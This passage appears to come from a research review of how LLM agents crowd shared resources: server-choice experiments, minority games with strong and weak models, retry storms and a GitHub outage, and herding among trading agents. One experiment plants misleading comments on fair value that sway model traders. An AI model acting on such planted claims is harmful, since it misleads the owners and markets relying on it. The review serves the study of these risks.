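Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the paradox cannot occur in a network made of one or more sections in a row, where every route within a section has at least one road that no other route uses. They expect few real networks to have this structure. In any other network, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) reports that ring-shaped networks are also immune, and that every network is immune under another definition of performance, so the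 extent of the problem depends on how one measures harm.

Braess's paradox can't occur with two parallel roads or two servers side by side, so it can't explain why agents stay stuck on the crowded road. Better learning would get them off that road, but it would not keep drivers off the shortcut that causes the paradox.

### A server that recovers

Agents sometimes leave capacity idle because they lack information. In their server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one job and four rounds to get it processed. Server B could handle two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six per round. If a server received too many requests, it picked jobs at random, and rejected agents could try again until the deadline. The status report was always two rounds old, so in the last two rounds it still showed A as down.

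Agents rarely discovered server A's recovery without help. Ezaki and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 after two rounds in which a program had sent every job to B. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of how the report worked, the agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. When they were given a 69-word description of how A might recover, and the report gave a separate observation time for each server, Luna chose A 58% of the time and Haiku 99%. With the same description but a more compact report, they chose A about 1% of the time.

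Luna, the model more reluctant to switch, used the servers better. Twelve jobs remained in that round and the servers could handle eight. Luna's groups completed 7.5 on average because some agents stayed with B, while Haiku's completed 6.1 because nearly all agents moved to A.

### The last round

To separate discovery from sharing, a program then fixed the first three rounds so that seven jobs were done, including one at A. Nine agents remained, with one round left and room for six jobs at A and two at B. Some groups saw a record that A had just processed a request. If m agents request A and b request B, the number of jobs completed is

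min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If each agent chooses A with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of completed jobs is highest at p ≈ 0.74. The group then completes eight jobs about 54% of the time, seven 34% of the time and fewer in the remaining 12%.

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Seven request A and two request B | 8 |
| Independently, A with probability 0.74 | 7.40 |
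| Independently, A with probability 0.81 (symmetric equilibrium) | 7.29 |
| All request A | 6 |

As with the frozen road, each agent has a reason to switch when everyone requests A. Each succeeds with probability 6/9, but an agent that moved to B alone would be certain to succeed.

Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of each of five models under three conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the last round.

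| Model | No record of A's success | Record shown | Record and a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

After seeing the record, four of the models sent at least 98% of their requests to A. Gemini's agents sent 68% of theirs to B, the smaller server, and it is unclear why. The record helped Sol a lot, because almost all of its agents went to B without it. It didn't reliably help the other models, because many of their agents already tried A without the record or, in Gemini's case, moved away from A after seeing it.

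No model that saw the record without a private number reached 7.40, although Sol and Opus reasoned before answering. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained didn't reduce crowding overall. Fresher reports didn't prevent crowding either. When the status report was only one round old and already showed the recovery, Haiku's agents all chose A without any record of success.

The agents chose at the same time and couldn't see one another's choices, so they were not following one another. Ezaki and colleagues estimated the probability of each choice from some groups, then used it to predict how many jobs other groups would complete if their agents chose independently. In the conditions where choices varied, the predictions were off by 0.06 jobs on average. The loss occurred because each agent's probability of choosing A was close to 1.

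### One number for everyone, or one each

Private numbers helped Sol and Gemini even though the prompt didn't tell them what to do with the numbers. In one test, Sol's agents turned their numbers into a rule for splitting up. They never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher.

Ezaki and colleagues then tested whether the number itself helped or the differences between agents did. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers, so across all groups the agents received exactly the same set of prompts, and only the grouping changed.

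| Model | No number | One number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 74% of the time with a shared number and 73% with different numbers, both close to the best probability. But with a shared number, every agent chose A in 17 of 24 groups, and in the other seven most agents chose B and the group completed only two to four jobs. Sol did worse with a shared number than with none. These results are the clearest evidence that a good average is not enough if the agents' choices are correlated.

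Ezaki and colleagues also tested explicit rules for using private numbers. A complete rule told agents with a number below 0.22 (roughly two ninths) to request B and the others to request A. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Even when every agent follows the rule, the group may complete fewer than eight jobs, because the number of agents below 0.22 varies and both servers fill only when that number is two or three. Guaranteeing eight would require assigned roles, another round with feedback, or numbers distributed so that exactly two or three agents request B.

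A partial rule directed only the agents below 0.22 and let the others decide, and its effects were less predictable. It raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of Luna's undirected agents also chose B. In a later test, where the agents also knew that nine remained, the same rule raised Luna's result from 7.12 to 7.67.

### When crowding costs nothing

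Herding onto one server does no harm if that server can do all the work in time. Suppose n jobs remain, with h rounds left and servers that can handle a and b jobs per round. If everyone requests the first server in every round, the number of jobs lost is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

| Situation | Most jobs possible | Completed if all request A | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities 6 and 2, one round | 8 | 6 | 2 |
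| Capacity of A reduced to 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Only six jobs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two rounds left | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Haiku's agents chose A every time they saw the record, and their losses matched the last column exactly. Luna's agents lost 1.96, 1.25, 0 and 0 jobs. When A's capacity was 3, showing the record reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75 because it drew agents away from a split that had been working well.

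Crowding can also delay jobs without losing any. In a version without any failure, Luna's agents saw how many requests each server received in the previous round. All 16 requested A, the ten rejected agents all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. After three rounds they had completed 14 jobs, though a good split would have finished all 16 in two. All 16 agents still met the four-round deadline. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

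### The same facts in another format

How a report presents the same facts can determine whether agents act together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. In each of 100 rounds, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The prompt didn't ask the agents to gather in one place.

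Some groups read six numbers that summarized the positions, and others read a 24-bin histogram. GPT-5.4 mini agents that read the summary gathered closely together in all 12 runs in which their moves brought them towards one another, while those that read a histogram never did. But when each move was larger, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in every run with histograms and in none with the summary.

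The summary leaves out details that the histogram includes, so this comparison changes both content and format. When Ezaki and colleagues laid out the same six numbers as a table, GPT's choices changed in 21 of 48 test situations. They didn't test whether changing the layout alone would change how a group behaves. The agents also had no resource to share, so the experiment doesn't show which format would spread demand. But because the effect reversed between GPT and Claude, a format that keeps one model's agents from moving together may do the opposite for another's.

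## What is a stronger model worth when many agents use it?

A stronger model is worth most while few agents use it. When agents gain by choosing differently from one another, a stronger model benefits by predicting the others' choices, and each additional agent that uses it leaves less to gain. Once enough agents use it, its advantage may disappear, or its users may crowd onto the same resource and do worse than agents on a weaker model.

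### Players with longer memories

In the minority game, a player that remembers more rounds is a simple version of a stronger model. In a crowded population, it can exploit the patterns that remain in sequences of rounds too long for the others to remember.

*Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) simulated 101 players with seven strategies each, some with a memory of 3 rounds and the others with a memory of 6. The long-memory players won more than half their rounds on average, as long as they made up no more than about 55% of the population. The average player in a population with equal memories can never win that often, because the winning side is always the smaller one. When the simulation used a random history instead of the true one, the long-memory players did worse than a coin toss, so their advantage came from real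 patterns that the short-memory players had left.

When there were more than 60 short-memory players, they still won as often as in a population of their own. The population as a whole won most often with about 35 short-memory and 65 long-memory players. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* derives the same benefit of mixing by treating the two groups as independent. If two halves of a population swing independently and by similar amounts, the total swings about 30% less than if everyone belonged to one group. When nearly everyone had the longer memory, it gave no advantage, and a lone short-memory player won as often as the average long-memory player.

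An advantage is also useful only if there are other players to exploit. In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang (2000) divide the players into producers, who always follow one strategy, and speculators, who switch between two. Producers represent businesses that use a market for purposes such as selling their goods and don't try to time it. Speculators profited on average only if there were more than about 1.87 producers for every history the players could tell apart, or about 120 producers for a memory of 6 rounds. Beyond a certain number of speculators, each new one reduced the average gain.

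Challet and colleagues also gave one player a memory one round longer than everyone else's. That player did better than the others in a crowded population but worse in an uncrowded one, because doubling the number of histories takes an uncrowded population further from the best ratio of histories to players. For a memory of 3, the advantage began at about 32 players.

Challet and Zhang concluded that players with longer memories do better. In their population of 1,001 players with memories from 1 to 10, average winnings rose up to a memory of about 6 and then levelled off. Li, Riolo and Savit, in *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, dispute this as a general rule. Every 20,000 rounds, they gave some of the poorest players new strategies, often with a different memory length. At first, players with a memory of about 6 did best. After hundreds of these replacements,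 players with short memories were the richest, and those with a memory above about 7 (in a population of 401) did no better than if they had chosen at random. Li and colleagues explain that there were too few long-memory players to coordinate over so many histories.

### Buying better information

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes the same decline in a market where traders can pay to learn more about an asset's future return. Those who pay tend to buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive, and they profit from trading with those who didn't pay. As more traders pay, their trades move the price more, which reveals more of their information to everyone, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders therefore buy information only until the profit from it just covers its cost.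 Prices can't reveal all the information, because then nobody would pay for it, and if nobody paid, a single trader could profit by paying.

Language models' advantage in trading may already be shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites evidence that their readings of news headlines predict later price movements less well as more traders use the models.

Better-informed drivers also lose their advantage as they become more common. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2018) finds that the advantage of having better information never grows as more drivers get it. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) finds a threshold share of well-informed drivers above which both groups have the same costs. In some cases, a driver still gains by becoming informed even when having more informed drivers raises the total cost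 across all drivers.

In this model, the advantage of knowing more falls to zero but never becomes negative. A driver who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge and choose as the others do, so in equilibrium that driver does no worse than they do. A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one only if its users fail to allow for others who reason the same way.

### The threshold share

Chong and colleagues tested whether language-model agents make this mistake. They put strong and weak models in the same minority game and varied the share f of agents that used the strong one, whereas Mori and Johnson had compared groups of larger models with groups of smaller ones.

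The theory uses two numbers. The crowd's lean, ε, measures how predictable the weak agents are. After a given history, each weak agent picks the side the crowd favors with probability ½ + ε. The strong model's reliability, q, is the probability that a strong agent picks the other side, which it expects to be emptier.

On average, a weak agent adds (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε votes to the side that the crowd favors. A strong agent subtracts q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 votes from it. That side therefore stays the fuller one as long as

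2ε(1 − f) > (2q − 1)f,

and the two sides balance at the threshold share

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 from their experiment. With these values, a weak agent adds 0.078 votes on average and a strong one subtracts 0.474, so each strong agent cancels out about six weak ones. The threshold share of strong agents is 0.078/0.552, or about 14%.

In a large population below the threshold, the strong agents' forecast is correct. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, they gain 0.474 per round on average and the weak agents lose 0.078, an advantage of 0.552. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how the strong agents treat one another.

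If the stronger agents all keep following the same rule, they crowd onto the side they expect to be empty and make it the fuller one. They then lose 0.474 per round, while the weak agents gain 0.078. In a large population, the stronger agents' advantage flips from +0.552 to −0.552 once their share crosses 14%. Above that share, a more reliable model hurts its users more because it sends more of them to the fuller side.

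If the strong agents share, just enough of them choose the emptier side to fill it, and the rest accept the fuller side. The weak agents still lose 2ε each. The strong agents divide these losses among themselves, so each gains 2ε(1 − f)/f on average, and the advantage is 2ε/f. This doesn't depend on q, so a better model no longer raises the most its users can gain. No strong agent on the fuller side could gain by moving, because that would make the other side the majority. But identical agents can't tell which of them should accept the fuller side, so they again need a way to break the symmetry.

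| Share using the strong model | Advantage if they herd | Advantage if they share | Strong agents' own score if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.55 | +0.55 | +0.47 |
| 25% | −0.55 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| 50% | −0.55 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 90% | −0.55 | +0.09 | +0.01 |

If owners saw these scores and switched models a few at a time, herding would keep the stronger model's share near 14%, because owners would gain by upgrading when the share was below that threshold and by downgrading when it was above. In practice, owners probably choose a model mainly for the work it does, so the stronger model's share could pass 14% even if its users then do worse when competing for a scarce resource.

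### Eleven agents and two models

The pilot used the 11-agent game in which groups of Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a volatility of 2.59 against 1.00. Chong and colleagues also mixed the two, treating Pro as the strong model and Flash-Lite as the weak one, and didn't tell the agents which models the others used. The table compares the measured advantage with three predictions for a group of this size. Chance often decides the majority among 11 agents, so the herding prediction changes gradually instead of flipping at once.

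| Strong agents (of 11) | Strong agents' score | Weak agents' score | Measured advantage | Predicted: herding | Predicted: sharing | Predicted: shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

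A single strong agent did better than the others, though it still lost 0.13 per round. With two or three strong agents, the advantage disappeared, and with six it became a clear disadvantage.

Six strong agents would have benefited greatly from splitting evenly between the two sides. With three on each side, they would have broken even as a group, whatever the other five chose. The five weak agents would then have determined the majority and, if they flipped fair coins, each lost 0.375 per round on average.

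The strong agents' choices had a pairwise correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups. This matches the theory, which predicts a correlation of (2q − 1)² = 0.22 for copies whose probability of picking a side switches between q = 0.737 and 1 − q = 0.263. The weak agents' correlation was close to zero. Different models may have the same problem, since *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between models' simulated trading decisions rises with capability.

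### Did the strong model read the crowd?

The herding prediction assumes that strong agents work out which side the weak agents favor and choose the other. But six strong agents out of 11 would also usually lose if they shared a rule that ignores the crowd, such as always choosing the side that lost two rounds ago. Six agents that lean the same way usually form the majority, whichever side they favor. Chong and colleagues calculated an advantage of −0.28 for such a rule, almost the same as the −0.30 from herding.

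The two explanations differ most when there is only one strong agent, which can't form a crowd. Its advantage should be +0.10 if it reads the crowd and +0.01 if it doesn't. The measured advantage was +0.11 with a standard error of 0.13, which fits both explanations. A more direct check was also inconclusive. The strong agents chose against the crowd's lean in 54% of cases, compared with 60% expected if they read it and 50% if they ignored it.

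Copies of any predictable model could therefore lose in the same way, whether or not the model is strong. Using the same model isn't enough to cause the loss, since 11 copies of Flash-Lite matched coin flips. The difference in this pilot was that Pro's choices followed the history much more closely than Flash-Lite's. Giving most of the agents a mid-range model could help separate the effects of capability and predictability.

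### How much the pilot can show

Chong and colleagues ran only two or three games for each number of strong agents without private random numbers. The result for a single strong agent is based on 150 choices.

The close match between the predicted threshold of 0.14 and the measured one of 0.13 is also weak evidence. Given the size of the pilot, the prediction could have ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, or about one to three strong agents out of 11. The measured value depends on treating an advantage of 0.05 or less as zero, and a cutoff of exactly zero moves it to 0.17. The weak agents' lean is uncertain too. In simulations with no lean, the same method gave an average estimate of 0.022, and about 2% of runs reached 0.039. If the true lean were zero, a strong agent would have nothing to exploit and the threshold would be zero.

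The loss with six strong agents is the best-supported result, because it appeared in both games (−0.25 and −0.41) and has the opposite sign from the sharing prediction. Chong and colleagues didn't test four or five strong agents, so the loss could begin anywhere between three and six.

### Randomizing more as adoption grows

Strong agents could avoid herding without messages if each sometimes replaced its choice with a private coin flip. If they do this with probability r, each subtracts only (1 − r)(2q − 1) votes from the favored side instead of 2q − 1. Their forecast stays correct as long as r is above

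r* = 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

With the pilot's estimates, the minimum rate is 26% for two strong agents out of 11, 56% for three and 86% for six. These rates are approximate because the formula assumes a large population. At a rate just above the minimum, the strong agents earn almost as much as they would by sharing perfectly. As the share of strong agents approaches 100%, so does the minimum rate, and at 100% the model's forecasts no longer affect what its users do.

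Randomizing at a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem. If strong agents always randomized half the time, the threshold would rise from 14% to 25%, but they would still lose above it. Below 14%, randomizing would halve their gain and bring no benefit.

Chong and colleagues tested private randomness by giving every agent a random number between 0 and 1 in each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between strong agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but barely changed in groups with three. The strong agents did not regain their advantage, which was −0.04, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.24 in groups with one, two, three and six of them. The lone strong agent also lost the advantage it had without the random numbers.

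The strong agents seldom used the number to randomize their choices. Their choices matched the rule "pick A if the number is below one half" in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. About 16% of choices therefore followed the number, far fewer than the 86% that six strong agents would need. The estimate of q fell from 0.737 to 0.652, more than this much randomizing would explain, so the number may also have changed the agents' reasoning in other ways.

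The test's result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the weak agents also received random numbers and their lean shrank too, which left the strong agents less to exploit. Second, Chong and colleagues ran only one game with random numbers and six strong agents. Even randomizing at the right rate would leave an advantage of only about 0.14 in a large population, which is less than the difference between the two games without random numbers.

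Randomness is more reliable when a program applies it, as in the thermal minority game. But the program still has to randomize at the right rate, which depends on how many competitors use the same model, and an agent usually can't see that. Chong and colleagues suggest that agents could set the rate from their own recent losses, but they haven't tested this.

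## Do these conditions hold in compute, online services and markets?

These conditions hold only in part. Agents that call the same online service often run identical software and react to the same failures, so they can crowd together much as the agents in the experiments did. But they have different tasks and start at different times, which spreads them out. Traders see the same prices and news, but a trader who joins a crowd can profit for a while, so a market isn't always an anti-coordination game. No published study appears to have measured the pairwise correlation between deployed agents' choices in any of these settings.

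| | Computing capacity for AI models | Other online services | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all agents see | Published limits, status page | Status page, similar error messages | Prices, news, rankings on a trading platform |
| How old it is | Own remaining quota: current; status page: often minutes | Own errors: current; status page: often minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| What differs between agents | Tasks, start times, quotas | Tasks, start times, sometimes software | Money, holdings, owners' instructions, sometimes models |
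| What happens to those refused | They wait, retry or lose their work | They retry, often automatically | Nobody refuses them, but latecomers get worse prices |

### Limits and queues

An agent that calls a model provider rarely has two equal servers to choose from. It needs the service for its task, so its main choice is when to call, and each moment is like a separate night at the bar.

Providers protect themselves with rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer can use per minute. A request above the limit returns error code 429, meaning that the sender should slow down, and a Retry-After field gives the time to wait. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) contrasts this with codes from 500 upwards, which indicate a server fault that may be gone on a second try, and with codes such as 400 and 401, after which the same request will fail again. If many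 agents hit a limit together and receive the same waiting time, it acts as a shared signal and they all retry at once.

Some services queue requests instead of refusing them. Crowding then causes delay, which is harmless until it exceeds the time senders will wait. By default, Spring AI, a common toolkit for connecting programs to models, times out a call after 60 seconds and retries up to three times. If the queue takes 90 seconds, each task can therefore add four requests to it, and the service may process requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

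Each customer has its own limit, so the agents that crowd one another out often belong to one owner. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 copies of the coding agent Claude Code at once on a single account. Three died from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service had enough capacity to handle all 11 one after another. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that all 11 would have survived if started five seconds apart. In their simulations with a limit of 50 requests per minute, all five agents finished, but every agent failed in groups of 10, 20 and 50. The simulated agents died at their first unrecoverable error, so these failure rates are higher than they would be for agents that wait and try again.

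Agents with different owners can also start at the same time by accident. *Event-Driven Agent Scheduling* (2026) gives the example of 200 customers who each schedule an agent for the top of the hour. If each job takes 45 seconds, all 200 run at once, whereas only two or three would run at any moment if the start times were spread evenly across the hour. The crowding comes from the owners' preference for round numbers, not from poor decisions by the agents.

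### How retries prolong an outage

Retrying usually helps a single agent, because many faults disappear within seconds, but it causes trouble when many agents retry at the same time. Suppose 100 agents call a service that allows 15 requests per minute in total. It serves 15 and refuses 85, which try again every 10 seconds. If refused requests also count towards the limit, the previous minute always contains far more than 15 requests, so the service never serves any of the 85. If they give up after three retries, they all fail within half a minute, though the service could have served all 100 agents in seven minutes.

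Pandey and Singh (2026) ran into this problem in *ContinuityBench* with 100 simultaneous conversations. When the main model provider failed, their program moved the conversations to a backup provider with a strict limit. Retries at fixed intervals then locked the conversations out of the backup as well. The retries kept the lockout going until Pandey and Singh made the waiting times grow and vary at random.

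A retry storm can also outlast the fault that started it. Suppose a service can do 1,000 units of work per second, a normal request takes one unit, and 900 new tasks arrive each second. A brief fault makes every request fail, and each task tries up to four times, so 3,600 requests arrive per second. If refusing a request takes 0.3 units, refusing them all would take 1,080 units per second, which is more than the service can do. It then has no capacity left for real work even after the fault is gone, though it could handle all 900 tasks if each were sent only once.

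Something like this happened on August 17, 2026, at GitHub, a site where programmers and coding agents store and change software. According to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026), a new peak in traffic overloaded the equipment that distributes requests in one data center, and logins slowed or failed across many services. The delays triggered a bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, that made it send the same request repeatedly. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub figures quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026).

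GitHub's engineers couldn't repair every copy of VS Code during the outage, so they blocked the repeated requests and then let traffic back in gradually. The incident lasted 7 hours and 35 minutes. The copies acted alike because they ran the same code, not because of how a language model reasons. Agents that reason independently can still retry at the same time if the programs around them share a retry rule.

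### Did AI agents overload GitHub?

AI agents probably made up a large part of the load on GitHub, but there is no evidence that their choices were correlated. In an April update on its availability, GitHub (2026) attributed its capacity problems mainly to the rapid growth of work by coding agents since December 2025. It began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times. Campbell (2026) reports that the number of saved code changes doubled in the months before the August outage.

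Growth in load explains only part of the rise in GitHub's incidents. According to the trade publication LeadDev, GitHub had 257 incidents between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 119 in 2024. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that load grew about 3.5 times over two years, which it doesn't consider extreme, and asks why other companies cope. Several of GitHub's incidents had causes unrelated to traffic, such as a failed change of passwords between internal systems and an accidentally deleted address record.

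Two incidents come closer to the mechanisms in the experiments. According to GitHub's April report (2026), a bug on April 9 applied one customer's rate limit to all customers. About 84% of requests to start a new agent session were delayed, in four separate waves, and the longest wait was 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. Separate limits normally keep one customer's crowding from affecting the others, but the bug removed that separation. On August 26, a burst of events arrived during the daily peak and overloaded a database that starts automated jobs. Customers' demand predictably peaks at the same time of day because they share working hours.

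In a third case, on April 27, traffic from more than 600,000 internet addresses overloaded GitHub's search. This traffic made up 30% of the day's searches but arrived within four hours, and the requests carried matching details about their sender. That points to one operator controlling many machines rather than independent agents herding.

GitHub's reports clearly show that average demand is too high, but their evidence of swings in demand comes mainly from retries. To find out whether agents crowd because they make similar decisions, an operator would have to compare the timing of unrelated customers' requests with the timing expected if those customers acted independently, after allowing for working hours and schedules.

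### What traders share

Language models can influence a market without making any trades. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 outages of AI services with trades on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. It covers bots that profit from price differences between exchanges, or from buying just before someone else's large order and selling just after. During the outages, fewer people released new trading code, but existing bots traded as usual. Models therefore seem to help write the bots in this market but not choose their trades. If many owners ask the same model for a trading program, their programs could stay similar for as long as they run, but *AIDA* did not measure how similar they were. The fifty most active addresses still made about two thirds of the trades.

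People who trade shares also depend on a common source. According to Singapore Management University, its accounting professor Cheng Qiang found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. This shows that many investors used the same provider, but not that they bought the same shares.

The most direct evidence about trading agents comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who work for the laboratory that built the systems they studied. In the first system, people put real money into 3,505 accounts, and a separate agent traded for each account over 21 days. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. They traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly for their popularity.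 Owners could write a strategy and adjust sliders for settings such as risk and trade size.

On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. Agents averaged only about one blockchain transaction every six hours, so independent choices at their usual pace would not produce such a burst. Something that many of them saw must have prompted it.

Two other figures from the same system are weaker evidence of herding:

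- The average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 0.30 to 0.47. This is the number of tokens that both held, divided by the number that at least one held. But the rules regularly removed the weakest token, and portfolios overlap more when there are fewer tokens to choose from.
- Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The whole population made about 100 transactions in an average ten minutes, so independent agents would also have produced many of these.

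Their second system shows that a shared signal can come from a common screen. Its agents traded about 100 contracts, mostly with pretend money at real prices, and saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Contracts on this list made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9% under random choice. Agents bought the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was nearly the same but not listed. The preference appeared with every type of strategy that owners had set, so different instructions did not remove the effect.

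Copies of a model don't always choose identical portfolios. *The Price of Thought* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models pick stocks several times from the same information. Two runs of the same model had between 36% and 66% of their picks in common on average, and never matched exactly.

Standard tools could measure how strongly deployed agents tend to make the same trades. One compares the share of traders who buy an asset with the share expected if they chose independently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that had applied such a measure, or the correlation between agents' positions, to agents' live trading.

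### When agreement helps and when it harms

In a market with a known fair value, agents that all act alike can improve the outcome. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market that varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each description, then subtracted the part of each trade that responded to the gap, since good traders should agree about that part. The rest of the trades were still correlated across models, more strongly when both models were more capable. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

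The remainder of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging many models could not reduce it below 0.010, which is about the variance left by averaging two independent models. These figures probably overstate the correlation between two single trades, because averaging five answers removes some of the chance variation. The link with capability is also less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests, because the 21 pairs behind it come from only seven models and so are not independent observations.

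In the second step, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its fair value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random, and each round's price change was proportional to purchases minus sales. The price stayed closer to fair value as models replaced more of the random traders. When all the traders were models, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively did better. They seem not to have reacted strongly enough to cause swings like those in the two-server example.

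Then every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With only model traders, the average gap between price and fair value rose to five to seven times the gap in a market with only random traders. Only 54% of Haiku's trades, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

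The size of this effect depends on the test's design. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, and the only contrary evidence any agent saw was the displayed value. A real market also has traders with other sources of information, who would profit by buying from the misled agents. The experiment still shows that replacing random traders with copies of a good model can make a market more or less accurate, depending on whether what the copies read is true.

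### What regulators say

Financial authorities have raised the same concern but do not yet have data on it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned in 2024 that reliance on similar models could make trading more correlated. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee pointed to the small number of model providers. In December 2025, the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board wrote that institutions using similar models might behave more alike and become harder to supervise. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors used generative AI for investment decisions.

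Research from within the Federal Reserve seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed other traders less than people did. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximize profit, the models followed others when that was the best choice.

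The two positions are compatible because they concern different behavior. Hansen and Lee tested imitation, in which a trader ignores its own information and copies earlier trades. The regulators worry about traders who reach the same conclusion from the same news without looking at one another. Thousands of agents that use the same model to read the same news will trade together even if each trusts its own reading and copies no one.

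### Markets that reward the crowd

The main objection to applying the minority game to markets is that a trader often gains by doing what most others do. A simple model shows when this is so. Let A be the number of buyers minus the number of sellers in one round, and suppose that the price rises by A. Someone who buys in this round pays the higher price, so their profit depends on A′, the difference in the next round. If a is +1 for a buyer and −1 for a seller, the profit is a × A′. Now suppose that on average A′ = cA. The expected profit is then

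c × a × A.

With 60 buyers and 40 sellers, the difference A is 20. If c is −0.5, the price falls by 10 in the next round and the sellers, the smaller group, win, as in the minority game. If c is +0.5, the price rises by another 10 and the buyers, the larger group, win, as in a majority game.

Traders' beliefs help determine c. If most traders expect a rise to continue, they buy after a rise, which makes it continue. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated market held strong beliefs of this kind and traded closely in line with them. In a market full of such agents, trading with the majority could be profitable for some time.

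The rewards change when many traders want to sell at once, because each needs a buyer. *AI Trading* (2026) cites the precedent of the "quant meltdown" of August 2007, which it describes as funds with similar strategies reducing their risk together and destabilizing the market. Each fund that sold lowered the value of the same holdings in other funds, which gave those funds a reason to sell too. Sharing a strategy had not been a problem until the funds needed to sell at the same time. They used statistical trading rules, long before language models existed.

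Withdrawals from investment funds also reward acting with others. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied a fund whose investors can take their money out early or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the investors who stay bear that loss. With N shares, W early withdrawals and a loss rate λ, an investor who stays receives

r × (N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W),

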